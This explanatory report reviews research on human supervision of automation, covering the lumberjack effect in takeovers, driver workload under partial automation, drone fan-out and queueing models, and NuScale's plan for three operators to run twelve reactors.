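The higher degree of automation also gave students little relief. The simulation paused every three minutes while they rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement from 1 to 10. Workload was slightly lower with the higher degree, but the difference could have arisen by chance (p = 0.08), and fatigue was about the same. Trust was clearly higher. Students with the lower degree raised more false alarms, since they had to judge the near misses themselves.

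Students' ratings before a failure were also related to whether they resolved the conflict that the software missed. When workload was one point above a student's own average, the odds of resolving the conflict were lower by a factor of 1.75. One extra point of fatigue lowered the odds by a factor of 1.40, while one extra point of trust raised them by a factor of 1.36. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that greater trust may have reflected a better sense of when the software would work.

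The evidence for these links is weaker than the evidence for the difference in speed. An earlier experiment by the same group, with the same higher degree of automation and 102 students from the same university, found that rising trust slowed takeovers but found no effect of workload. The new experiment did not reproduce the earlier results for trust or fatigue. Its participants were also novices who met a failure about every 15 minutes, so they had good reason to expect one.

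### Why more automation can mean a harder takeover

Earlier experiments had pointed to the same trade-off. As the degree of automation rises, people perform better and have less workload while the automation works, but their performance suffers more when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect, because "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall". Some of them had tested the idea in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation.

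The experiments measured different things, and few reported effect sizes, so the team combined rankings. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated, then ranked them again on each outcome. Two conditions tied if the difference between them was not statistically significant. The team calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how closely the two rankings agree. It is +1 if the outcome rises with every increase in automation, −1 if it falls with every increase, and 0 if there is no consistent relationship. The averages across the experiments were as follows.

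| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The workload result narrowly missed statistical significance. Six experiments found that more automation lowered workload, four found no difference, and two found that it raised workload. Rankings also show only the direction of an effect, not its size, so a takeover delayed by half a second counts as much as one delayed by a minute if both differences are statistically significant.

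The losses looked much worse in six experiments where the automation only gathered or analysed information in some conditions, but also chose or carried out an action in others. The average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The second figure is less reliable because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure. The same three researchers ran both, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis.

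There is still good reason to expect a jump at that point. Someone who chooses an action must first work out what is going on, and people remember what they work out for themselves better than what they are told. In the air traffic control experiment, students with the lower degree of automation had to estimate the future separation of every highlighted pair, so they kept studying where the aircraft were heading. Students with the higher degree had much less reason to look. When the automation missed a conflict, they had to spot the pair and then make a kind of judgement they had rarely needed during the session.

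This only partly supports the professional consensus in favour of moderate automation. The meta-analysis found no threshold below which automation brought benefits without drawbacks. The researchers advised keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a poor takeover would have serious consequences.

How much automation is worth having also depends on how often it fails. Suppose that an extra degree of automation saves an amount B each time it works, costs an amount C each time it fails, and fails with probability p. On average, it is worthwhile only if

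(1 − p) × B > p × C

If a bad takeover does 1,000 times as much harm as a routine success does good, the automation must fail less than about once in 1,000 uses to be worth using. Making it more reliable lowers the failure rate but may also make each failure more harmful, because an operator who sees one failure a year will probably handle it worse than a student who sees one every 15 minutes.

### The dispute over professional operators

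The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that the results would hold for professionals doing complex work. Their 2020 paper, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the predictions with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews followed procedures either manually or with software that automated them to one of three degrees. More automation had no detectable effect on workload or on performance after a failure. Situation awareness improved with more automation, although the lumberjack effect predicts that it will get worse.

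In an earlier talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) reanalysed several older simulator studies. In one, automating procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on workload, situation awareness or performance after a failure. However, most of the participants were engineers working alone, and they did not have to use the software. In another, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power while operators stood by to help when something failed. The researchers picked out 17 moments when the operators had probably lost track of the process and asked experts to examine them. They concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred.

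The talk also listed six realistic studies from other fields. Only two reported performance after a failure. One involved air traffic controllers, and the other was the study of automated nuclear procedures in which most participants were engineers. Neither found that more automation made performance worse.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the licensed-crew experiment was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect, which concerns failures of the automation people rely on. In this experiment, a plant valve failed to close while the procedure software kept working. Software that helps people manage faults, and does not fail itself, might well improve their performance when a valve sticks.

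They also criticised the measure of situation awareness, which asked operators how important various plant readings were. An experienced operator could know from general knowledge that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between doing routine work well and handling failures well. With eight crews in each counterbalanced group, it may also have been too small to detect a real difference.

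Finally, Wickens and colleagues thought their critics had given too little weight to the operators' own views. The crews reported more difficulty staying involved in the process as automation increased, as the lumberjack effect predicts. People can misjudge their own performance, but experienced operators may notice their margin for error shrinking before they make measurable mistakes.

In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and continued to warn designers that evidence for the effect in complex work was lacking. In a separate exchange, they argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so designers cannot use results from one to predict performance in the other. If they are right, larger laboratory studies would not settle whether the effect occurs in complex work.

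The point about the valve is the strongest criticism of the nuclear experiment, but it narrows what the lumberjack effect can explain. Many emergencies begin with a faulty part or sensor while the automation works as designed. In the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, for example, bad sensor data triggered an automatic function that the crews could not overcome. It makes little difference to a pilot whether the fault lay in the software or in the data it received.

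The nuclear results suggest either that crews with working software can handle a plant fault about equally well at several degrees of automation, or that any harm was too small for this experiment to detect. They don't show what the same crews would do if one of the software's instructions was wrong. The 18 experiments do cover failures of the automation itself. They are fairly convincing about the direction of the effect for people doing simplified tasks, but they can't show how large the loss would be for a trained crew whose members check one another. The air traffic control experiment had far more participants than the nuclear one, but they were also students, so it doesn't answer that question either.

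### Drivers who supervise their cars

Drivers have less training than control-room crews and usually less time to act. With partial automation (level 2), the car steers and controls its speed in some conditions, but the driver must watch the road throughout and take over whenever necessary. The car may not request a takeover, so the driver has to notice when one is needed. With conditional automation (level 3), the driver does not have to watch the road while the system is operating.

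Takeover time includes reaching for the wheel and any time the driver needs to look back at the road, work out what is happening and choose a response. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 31 metres every second. It would cover about 370 metres during the 12-second delay in the air traffic control experiment, although that delay is no guide to how long drivers take. Even a much shorter delay could use up all the time available.

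Supervising a partially automated car seems to be about as mentally demanding as driving manually. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants and found no overall difference in workload between the two. The estimated difference was 0.04 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.15), and even 0.2 is usually considered small.

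The results depended somewhat on how workload was measured. Drivers tended to rate manual driving as more demanding than automated driving, but the difference was not significant. Heart, brain and other bodily signals showed no clear difference. Drivers responded slightly more slowly to an extra signal, such as a light or a vibration, with automation on (by 0.13 standard deviations), which would normally suggest a higher workload.

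Having a second task affected the difference in ratings more. In studies where drivers had a second task in both modes, they rated manual driving 0.58 standard deviations more demanding than partially automated driving. Without a second task, the difference was only 0.06. Similarly, autopilots helped most in a busy cockpit simulator. Partial automation seems to make driving feel easier mainly when the driver has something else to do, which is also when a sudden takeover would be hardest.

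With partial automation on, drivers also spent more time looking at things unrelated to driving and less time looking at the road and mirrors, a medium-sized difference of 0.51. The evidence that they take up more tasks is weaker. The increase was large in simulators, but only three studies measured it there, and on real roads it was small and not statistically significant. These averages may hide the effect of habit. One road study of 32 drivers found no general increase in other manual tasks, but drivers with experience of partial automation did more of them when it was on.

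The US road safety regulator's guidelines for in-car devices treat a task as distracting if it requires single glances away from the road of more than two seconds, or more than 12 seconds of looking away in total. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 61 metres in two seconds. A driver who looks up after that long must work out again what the traffic is doing before choosing how to respond.

An earlier review, *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), found that drivers doing other tasks had worse situation awareness with either system than in manual driving. Adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed but leaves steering to the driver, who still has to watch the road. A highly automated car gives the driver more freedom to look elsewhere. Poor situation awareness and long glances make a slow takeover more likely, but neither measures takeover time or how many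 crashes the automation prevents by braking or staying in lane while the driver is looking away.

### Does attention shrink when there is little to do?

People may be slow to take over from automation because their attention shrinks when they have too little to do, as Mark Young described in his railway briefing. If this theory, which Young and Neville Stanton call "malleable attentional resources", is right, even a driver who has watched the road the whole time could respond slowly after a long, undemanding drive.

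Two of the driving studies provide some evidence for this theory. Researchers played a series of identical sounds with an occasional odd one and measured the brain's response to the odd sound. A larger response suggests that more attention is available. The response was larger in manual driving than in automated driving, both for 30 people on real roads and for 20 in a simulator, which is the opposite of what we would expect if automation freed capacity. The simulator group also rated automated driving as less mentally demanding, so they apparently had less attention to spare when the task demanded less, as the theory predicts.

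Response times are harder to interpret. Vasta and Biondi cite three studies in which responses to an extra signal slowed more over an automated drive than over a manual one. Shrinking attention could explain this, but so could rising workload from supervising the automation. In another study, responses became faster as the automated drive went on. A slow response alone doesn't show whether a driver has too much to do or too little, so the theory needs support from other measures taken at the same time.

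The lack of an overall difference in workload is also a problem for the theory, since attention should shrink only if demand falls. Vasta and Biondi suggest that bored drivers look around or pick up a phone to bring their workload back to a comfortable level. If so, their attention has moved elsewhere rather than shrunk. It can then return once they look at the road, whereas shrunken capacity would need time to recover. A useful experiment would compare takeovers after long automated and manual drives in which drivers had kept their eyes on the road.

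Griffiths and colleagues found that, among students with the higher degree of automation, the odds of resolving a missed conflict were 1.51 times lower for each point by which workload rose above the student's own average. This runs against the underload theory, which predicts the worst performance when workload is low. Engagement seemed to matter more, as each point of engagement above the group's average went with a response 3.39 seconds faster. But the students still had to accept and hand over aircraft, so few of them may have been underloaded. The researchers also measured workload without manipulating it, so something else may have caused both the higher ratings and the failures to resolve conflicts.

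The argument that supervisors' attentional capacity shrinks is plausible but incomplete. Supervisors may need some active work to stay ready if their capacity does shrink, but if their attention only wanders, designers might do better to redirect it to where it is needed.

### Showing what the automation is doing

One way to direct operators' attention is transparency, which here means showing them what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. This could spare them some of the work of piecing together what happened during a takeover, but it also gives them more to read. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) systematically reviews 17 experiments in fields where mistakes endanger people. About half of the experiments were military.

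Only two experiments found that the extra information increased workload. The evidence was longer gazes at the display in one and ratings by people who had more text to read in the other. Most of the other experiments that measured workload found no change or a reduction.

The benefits of transparency depended on the operator's job. In six experiments, people judged proposals, such as which drone to send on a mission. Transparency helped them accept good proposals and reject bad ones in three of these experiments, and made no difference to accuracy in another. Its effect on speed was mixed. In five other experiments, people supervised the automation and stepped in when necessary. Here, transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance.

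In the remaining six experiments, people only watched, and the evidence of a benefit was unclear. Two of these involved self-driving cars, and one found that more information about the car's actions did not improve situation awareness. Participants never had to intervene, so the results provide little evidence about takeovers.

Experiments with nuclear crews show how much display design can matter. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019), by Skraaning and Jamieson, reports three experiments with licensed operators in full-scope simulators. In the first two, displays showed what the automation was doing to individual pieces of equipment, with some of this information beside the equipment's symbol. Van de Merwe and colleagues report that operators responded faster, detected more problems and found the work less complex.

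In the third experiment, automation ran much of the plant, and separate screens showed what it was doing. Workload and situation awareness did not change, but operators became worse at detecting and checking problems. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the crews struggled to follow both the plant and the automation, and that the extra screens drew their attention away from the plant. Both the type of automation and the display had changed, so the experiment cannot show that the separate screens caused the decline.

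In a lecture for NASA, Wickens also recommended transparency to reduce the problems that a high degree of automation causes when it fails. Transparency is promising, but 12 of the review's 17 experiments used people who were not experts in the work, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. Some experiments reported too little statistical detail for the reviewers to combine effect sizes, so the review shows where transparency tends to help but not how many seconds it would save.

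Transparency also has to cover what the automation has missed. In the air traffic control experiment, the log recorded only the conflicts that the software resolved, so a missed conflict left no entry. A better display might mark every converging pair of aircraft that the software had checked and show how close they were predicted to get. An unmarked pair would then stand out, and if a prediction was wrong, the controller would at least have a number to question.

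## Drone operators: how many machines one person can supervise

The pilots and drivers in the previous sections each supervised one vehicle, but armed forces would like one person to supervise several. In 2007 the US military's Predator and Shadow drones each needed a crew of two, and the Department of Defense wanted to reverse that ratio, according to *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007), a review of experiments with multiple vehicles. If a drone can fly itself for a few minutes between decisions, its operator could spend those minutes attending to other drones.

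### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of machines one person can supervise at once without performance falling. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich calculated it from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a machine keeps working acceptably after a person stops attending to it. Interaction time is how long the person then takes to get it working acceptably again, including the time to understand the problem, choose a solution and enter a command.

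Neglect time is how long an operator can ignore a robot before its effectiveness drops below a threshold chosen by the designer. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot crossing a field of trees and rocks, and measure its effectiveness by how fast it approaches its target. The longer the operator ignores it, the more likely it is to have drifted off course or stopped at an obstacle, so its average effectiveness declines. Adding more rocks to the field shortens the same robot's neglect time.

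Each machine alternates between neglect and interaction, and takes up this fraction of the operator's attention:

attention demand = interaction time / (neglect time + interaction time)

If the machines are identical, the operator runs out of attention when these fractions add up to 1. Fan-out is therefore 1 divided by the attention demand:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

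Suppose a drone flies acceptably for 100 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of help. It takes up 20 of every 120 seconds, a sixth of the operator's time, so fan-out is 6. At any moment the operator is helping one drone, the "plus one" in the formula, while the other five fly on their own.

Designers can raise fan-out by lengthening neglect time or shortening interaction time, but higher fan-out isn't always better. A slower robot has a longer neglect time because it takes more time to reach the next obstacle, but it also gets less done. Olsen and Goodrich also describe a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but writing the instructions could take so long that the operator gained nothing.

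The formula describes a best case. One operator can manage six drones only if each drone needs help just as the operator finishes with the previous one, and the operator notices immediately. The operator would also have no free time.

### Adding the time that drones spend waiting

Real drones have to wait, either because the operator is helping another drone or because the operator hasn't noticed that they need help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added both kinds of waiting to the interaction time:

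fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 20 seconds of waiting per intervention, the example becomes 100 / 40 + 1 = 3.5, so the operator can supervise three drones instead of six.

To measure the waiting, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Nine had some piloting experience, but none had operated a real drone. The drones flew themselves. Participants changed the drones' routes and schedules when something unexpected happened, and answered questions from a simulated commander. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a new plan and one with 13.

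Three people used each of four versions of the planning software. The first showed the schedule as a table, and the second showed it as a timeline. The third added warnings of busy periods to the timeline and suggested ways to avoid them. The fourth armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

Waits averaged 264 seconds when operators hadn't noticed that a drone needed attention, compared with 35 seconds for waits in a queue. Typically, an operator forgot to fire on a target and left the drone circling, or let a drone fly into a threat area. In the busier session, including the waiting lowered the estimated fan-out (the number of drones one person can supervise) by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The smallest drop, 36%, was with software that fired automatically, so even the participants who used it left drones waiting.

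Participants who received warnings and suggestions struggled in the busier session. They spent their spare moments trying to perfect the schedule and lost track of the drones. The software was meant to spread out their work, but it also gave them a new, open-ended task.

Each version had only three participants, so the differences between versions are only suggestive. The researchers also counted a need as unnoticed whenever a drone had a problem and the participant was doing nothing else, so they could have included cases where the participant was thinking about the problem without touching the controls.

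The corrected formula also treats all waiting as if it used up the operator's time. That is reasonable when the operator was free to help a drone but hadn't noticed that it needed help. But when a drone waits in a queue, the operator is busy with another drone, and the formula has already counted that work as interaction time. The formula therefore probably underestimates fan-out when queues cause most of the waiting. Waiting also changes with the number of drones, so a figure measured with four doesn't apply to three or eight.

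### Why a busy operator falls behind

Utilisation is the fraction of available time that a person spends on tasks. An operator with a utilisation of 90% will usually be busy when a request arrives at a random moment, even though 10% of the operator's time is free.

The simplest model of a queue has one operator, who deals with requests in the order they arrive. Requests come at random and independently of one another, at a steady average rate. The time each one takes also varies randomly, with many short interventions and a few long ones. Let s be the average time an intervention takes, in seconds, r the average number of requests per second, and T the average time from request to completion. Utilisation is u = r × s.

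On average, r × T requests are waiting or in progress when a new one arrives. Each takes s seconds, and then the new request takes s seconds itself:

T = s + (r × T) × s = s + uT, so T = s / (1 − u)

For interventions that take 20 seconds on average, this gives:

| Utilisation | Average time from request to completion |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40 seconds |
| 70% | 67 seconds |
| 90% | 200 seconds |
| 95% | 400 seconds |

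Raising the share of time an operator is busy from 90% to 95% adds only three minutes of work per hour, but it doubles the time each drone takes to get back to normal.

The waiting times depend on the model's assumptions, and would be half as long if every intervention took exactly 20 seconds. The model also assumes that requests arrive at the same rate however many are already waiting, but in a small fleet the rate falls, because a drone waiting for help doesn't usually ask again. The results below for the example drones allow for this and let neglect and interaction times vary randomly around their averages of 100 and 20 seconds.

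| Drones | Operator busy | Average wait for help | Drones working unaided, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47% | 8 seconds | 2.4 |
| 4 | 60% | 13 seconds | 3.0 |
| 5 | 72% | 20 seconds | 3.6 |
| 6 | 81% | 28 seconds | 4.0 |

Each extra drone contributes less than the one before and makes all the others wait longer. Whether six is too many depends on the effect of a 28-second wait. It may not matter for a drone photographing crops, but it could lead to the loss of a drone flying towards a missile battery.

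The corrected formula used a 20-second wait to arrive at 3.5 drones, but in the table, five drones produce that wait. The formula's estimate is lower because it counts queueing time twice. However, the table assumes that the operator notices every request immediately, and Cummings and Mitchell's participants were far from doing so.

### The missile experiments and the 70% rule

Human factors researchers often treat 70% utilisation as the point beyond which performance suffers. Lee, Kolling and Lewis, in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control Task*, trace the rule to Schmidt's 1978 work. Schmidt measured task times in air traffic control simulations, then used a queueing model to estimate delays, which grew quickly as utilisation rose from 65% to 75%. The simple queueing formula has no threshold in that range. Waiting and intervention together take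 2.9 times as long as the intervention alone at 65% utilisation, 3.3 times at 70% and 4 times at 75%. The 70% figure is better understood as roughly where delays become hard to tolerate.

Later support came from a simulator study of the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that an operator can redirect in flight. Forty-two US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles, redirecting them to urgent targets while also doing secondary tasks. With 16 missiles, they performed significantly worse on three measures and had poorer situation awareness. Performance also fell significantly when operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Air traffic controllers' performance declines similarly when they handle 17 aircraft rather than 10 or 11.

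In an earlier experiment, Jones and Guerlain (2004, *Measuring the effectiveness of a "decision matrix" for missile retargeting decisions*) gave 42 university students the same numbers of missiles. A display that helped the students compare options was useful, but the results did not confirm previous estimates of how the number of missiles affects performance.

Lee and colleagues mention another study that found a decline at 70% among operators who used planning software to control several drones. The same researcher led that study and the Navy experiment, so the rule has less independent support than it seems to.

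Lee and colleagues' own experiment suggests that performance declines gradually as utilisation rises, with no threshold. Twenty-eight students set the speeds of simulated aircraft to avoid collisions, with breaks of 8 to 30 seconds between periods of work. The chance of an error rose linearly with utilisation, from about 33% at 70% utilisation to 36% at 90%. But the researchers calculated utilisation from the start of the latest break, so it always rose as the students went longer without a rest. The time without a rest might therefore explain all of the extra errors.

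### How many drones people have managed

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues compared six simulator studies of drones and missiles by the largest number of vehicles one person handled effectively. In all six, an autopilot kept the vehicles stable in flight, but the studies differed in how much navigation and mission planning they automated.

| What the automation did besides basic flying | Vehicles per person |
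|---|---|
| Nothing more | 1 |
| Helped with navigation or gave alerts | 2 |
| Helped with navigation and suggested decisions | 4–5 |
| Handled all navigation, leaving high-level decisions to the operator | 8–12 |

The trend is plausible, but the individual numbers are rough. The reviewers inferred the degree of automation from each study's description, and "effectively" generally meant that expert observers found the performance acceptable. The highest numbers also come from weapons on fast one-way flights, which leave an operator little time for anything but choosing a target.

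Controlling even four vehicles can overload one person. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier simulation in which one operator controlled four vehicles on a surveillance mission in benign conditions. The operator's workload exceeded the acceptable limit for most of the mission, especially when the operator had to communicate with others.

Designers can let one person supervise more vehicles by having the software act unless the operator objects, but a person with many vehicles has little time to judge each action. The US Army's Patriot missile system worked this way in Iraq, giving its operators about 15 seconds to veto an attack. The displays were confusing and often wrong, and the operators had too little training. The system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Fan-out would not have revealed this danger,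 because it counts how many machines keep working and doesn't measure bad decisions that nobody stopped.

Another way to raise fan-out is to give the interventions to someone else. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), 24 people monitored between three and nine simulated self-driving cars. They only had to spot the cars that might need help and pass them to a separate remote operator. Participants did best with five to seven cars, though they could cope with nine for a while. The fan-out formula predicts that someone who spends almost no time on interventions could supervise an almost unlimited number, because it leaves out the attention that watching takes even when nothing needs doing.

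People supervising only three cars had too little to do. They tended to micromanage the cars and handed over ones that didn't need help, which created unnecessary work for the remote operator.

### Switching between machines

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested a version of the formula by having groups of eight people race to search simulated mazes, with prizes for the fastest. Each person had 18 robots. Simple robots stopped at the first obstacle, "bounce" robots tried to get around it, and "plan" robots worked out a route past the obstacles they could sense.

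Earlier trials had shown that people step in before a robot needs help, when they see it heading for a dead end or don't trust it. Olsen and Wood therefore replaced neglect time with activity time, the time a robot makes progress before it stops or gets a new command. They estimated fan-out by counting how many robots were active at once, and divided activity time by fan-out to estimate the effort of each interaction. All the robots had the same controls, so if the formula was right, the effort should have been the same for each type of robot.

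Average fan-out was 1.5 for the simple robots, 2.9 for the bounce robots and 5.1 for the plan robots, but the estimated effort was nearly the same for all three, at 3.1, 2.8 and 2.9, with no significant difference. On a smaller display that forced people to scroll, the effort rose by between 25% and 46%, as expected with a worse interface.

The formula worked less well when the researchers changed the robots' speed. As the bounce robots got faster, people could keep fewer of them active, and fan-out fell from 4.4 to 1.6. The effort of each interaction also fell, from 3.5 to 2.5, although the controls were the same. Olsen and Wood attribute this to people with fewer active robots spending less time deciding which one to help and catching up on its situation. If so, interaction time grows with the fleet. In the drone example, an increase in interaction time from 20 to 30 seconds would reduce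 fan-out from 6 to 4.3, without counting any waiting time.

Olsen and Goodrich thought that, however capable the robots were, the number one person could supervise (the fan-out) was probably limited most by the time needed to catch up after switching between them. The new robot's camera shows what is in front of it, but the operator has to remember or look for whatever is beside and behind it. Software can save time by choosing which robot to show next, but the operator may then take longer to work out why that robot needs attention. The software can also choose badly. If it always picks the robot making the least progress, it will keep returning to one with a broken wheel that the operator should abandon.

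How long operators take to switch between drones is still unclear. Cummings and Mitchell could record when a participant selected a drone, but not when the participant had understood its situation, so they couldn't separate the time spent catching up from the rest of the interaction.

### Mixed and changing fleets

The formula assumes identical machines. For a mixed fleet, an operator could instead add up the share of their time that each machine takes. Each drone in the example takes a sixth, and a ground robot that needs 20 seconds of help after every 40 seconds of working alone takes a third, so two of each would take all of the operator's time. This sum leaves out the effort of remembering how each type behaves. The 2007 review of drone and missile studies found no experiments on mixed fleets of drones.

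The type of vehicle can affect an operator's workload and situation awareness. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had 18 people watch for other vehicles converging on a self-driving ground vehicle or a drone. Participants reported a higher workload and poorer situation awareness with the drone. This may be because hazards could approach the drone from 14 positions at three altitudes, but the ground vehicle from only eight positions. A vest that signalled the location of hazards by vibrating improved situation awareness without raising workload. Participants monitored only one vehicle at a time, so the experiment did not measure the effect of switching between types.

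Fleets also change size as machines fail or join a mission. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed people seven-second clips of drones flying in a group. One drone disappeared during each clip, and participants had to name its colour and then rate their workload from 1 to 7. The group changed by two drones at a time in one study of 16 people, and by four to 16 drones in another study of 18 people.

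People tended to rate their workload for a group of a given size slightly higher if the previous group had been a little larger, and slightly lower if it had been a little smaller. Hunt and colleagues think some of the earlier load carries over. People may also have started from their last rating and adjusted it too little, but that doesn't easily explain why the pattern faded after larger changes in group size. Accuracy fell when the group grew by eight or more, and improved when it shrank by that much.

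These effects are modest, and the task involved only watching. They give some reason to add drones a few at a time, but don't show how long an operator who also gives commands would take to adjust.

### When requests arrive together

The queue model assumes that requests are independent, but a storm or a lost satellite signal can affect every machine at once, as a blackout did to driverless taxis in San Francisco. If six of the example drones need help at the same moment, the last one waits 100 seconds. If nothing else happens in that hour, the operator has two minutes of work and an average utilisation of about 3%, which would make it look as if the operator could take on many more drones.

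Averages can hide overload in much larger fleets too. Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a study in which one person supervised 100 ground and aerial robots. An algorithm estimated the supervisor's workload throughout, and 95% of the estimates were in the normal range. But during one mission, the supervisor was overloaded for 3 minutes and 35 seconds straight. The example drones would each have needed help about twice in that time. Supervisors like this may need software that takes over tasks during the busiest minutes more than they need a lower average workload.

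Operators can also share peaks in workload. Saephan and Sadler (2025), in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, discuss teams of remote pilots who jointly manage a larger number of aircraft. In the simple queue model, one pilot at 70% utilisation completes a 20-second request an average of 67 seconds after it arrives. If two such pilots combine their queues, and whoever is free takes the next request, the average falls to 39 seconds. But each pilot then has to deal with aircraft that the other has been following. If catching up lengthened the average intervention from 20 seconds to just over 23, the benefit would disappear.

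## Nuclear control rooms: three operators for twelve reactors

NuScale Power, a US company that designs small nuclear reactors, wanted three licensed operators to run up to twelve reactors from one control room. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepted the plan in May 2021. Drone designers let one person supervise more machines by reducing how often each machine needs help. NuScale did this too, but its plan relies mainly on reactors that can tolerate a long delay before an operator responds.

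### From twelve operators to three

In NuScale's original design, each reactor, which the company calls a module, produced 50 megawatts, so a full plant of twelve produced 600, less than many single reactors do. US rules require a licensed operator at the controls for each fuelled reactor, so the plant would have needed up to twelve. The operator of a 1,000-megawatt reactor is responsible for 20 times as much power as the operator of one module, so small reactors staffed in the usual way would have much higher labour costs per unit of electricity.

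The rules also set a minimum crew, but their staffing table does not cover more than two reactors run from one control room. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), which independently advises the NRC, thought a footnote to the table implied six licensed operators for three reactors (*NuScale Topical Report*, 2021).

In 2015 NuScale proposed six operators for twelve reactors. That crew did well in simulator tests in 2016, so the company tested a crew of three in 2019. The staffing plan that NuScale (2021) published with the NRC's evaluation shows what happened to the other three jobs.

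| Role | Crew of six | Crew of three |
|---|---|---|
| Shift manager | 1 | Combined with supervisor |
| Control room supervisor | 1 | 1 |
| Shift technical advisor | 1 | None |
| Reactor operators | 3 | 2, one with a senior licence |

One of the three may be elsewhere on the site, so at times only two people will be watching twelve reactors. But the count of three leaves out several people who do related work. An additional senior operator supervises refuelling, a work control centre helps manage maintenance when the control room is busy, and someone without an operator's licence handles calls to outside agencies in an emergency. The crew can't be asked to fight fires or give first aid.

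The shift in the 2019 test also included four non-licensed operators. NuScale's *Revised Staffing Plan Validation Test Report* (2020) explains that observers tracked how the crew used these operators, because managing them adds to the crew's workload, but did not evaluate the operators themselves. The test therefore can't show whether a smaller control room crew leaves more work for people outside it.

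### What the plant does and what people do

Operators do not have to do anything in a "design-basis" accident, one that the designers must show the plant can withstand. Automatic systems put the module in a safe state and keep it there for at least 72 hours, even if some equipment fails, according to the NRC's *Elimination of the Shift Technical Advisor for the NuScale Design* (2021).

NuScale's risk analysis identified only two important operator actions, both for much less likely accidents in which several safety systems fail. Each adds water to either the reactor vessel or the containment vessel around it, and one operator can do it from the control room.

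If safety were the only concern, and each reactor needed 15 minutes of attention every 72 hours, the fan-out formula would allow one person to supervise 289 reactors. But operators also have to keep the plant producing electricity, and they depend on automation to do that. The NRC's evaluation of NuScale's twelve-module design, *Human Factors Engineering*, notes that the design uses more automation than other US nuclear plants to keep the workload manageable. It also warns that automation can cause new kinds of error, either on its own or through how operators use it.

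NuScale told the NRC that this automation mainly helps operators produce electricity efficiently and has little effect on safety. If so, a failure could overload the crew without endangering a reactor. Pilots are worse off when an autopilot fails, because someone must start flying the aircraft at once.

One of the two reactor operators mainly monitors the twelve modules so the other can work through specific tasks. The supervisor directs both operators and decides whether an event counts as an emergency. In an accident, the crew mostly checks that the cooling systems are working and reports the plant's condition.

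The displays are meant to save operators from searching through twelve sets of readings. One screen shows trends for all the modules. Software continuously checks each module's critical safety functions, the few conditions that must hold to prevent a serious release of radiation, and alerts the crew if one is threatened. Alarms are ranked by priority and link directly to the right procedure for the affected module, which should make it harder to act on the wrong reactor. In the 2016 test, operators noticed an unexpected rise in one module's power within seconds after it appeared on the display.

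### When alarms arrive too fast to read

An accident at Texaco's oil refinery near Milford Haven in Wales shows why prioritising alarms matters. On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several of the refinery's units. The control system showed a valve as open when it was shut, and liquid built up while operators tried to keep one unit running. About five hours after the storm, some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people.

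Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that the two operators had faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. Even if they had divided the alarms perfectly, each would have had less than five seconds to read an alarm, work out what it meant and decide what to do. The investigators also found that the alarms were too numerous and poorly prioritized, and that the displays gave no clear overview of the process.

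A third operator would have raised the time per alarm to about seven seconds, which is still too short. The operators had missed that more liquid was entering the unit than leaving it. They needed fewer alarms, or a display that showed this imbalance.

NuScale's plant could have a similar problem because its modules share some systems. If a loss of outside power set off 25 alarms on each module, the crew would have 300. The priority levels and the display of safety functions should help if they pick out the few alarms that matter. NuScale listed the alarms when it rehearsed its test scenarios, but kept the lists in its internal records, so outsiders can't compare them with the alarms at Milford Haven.

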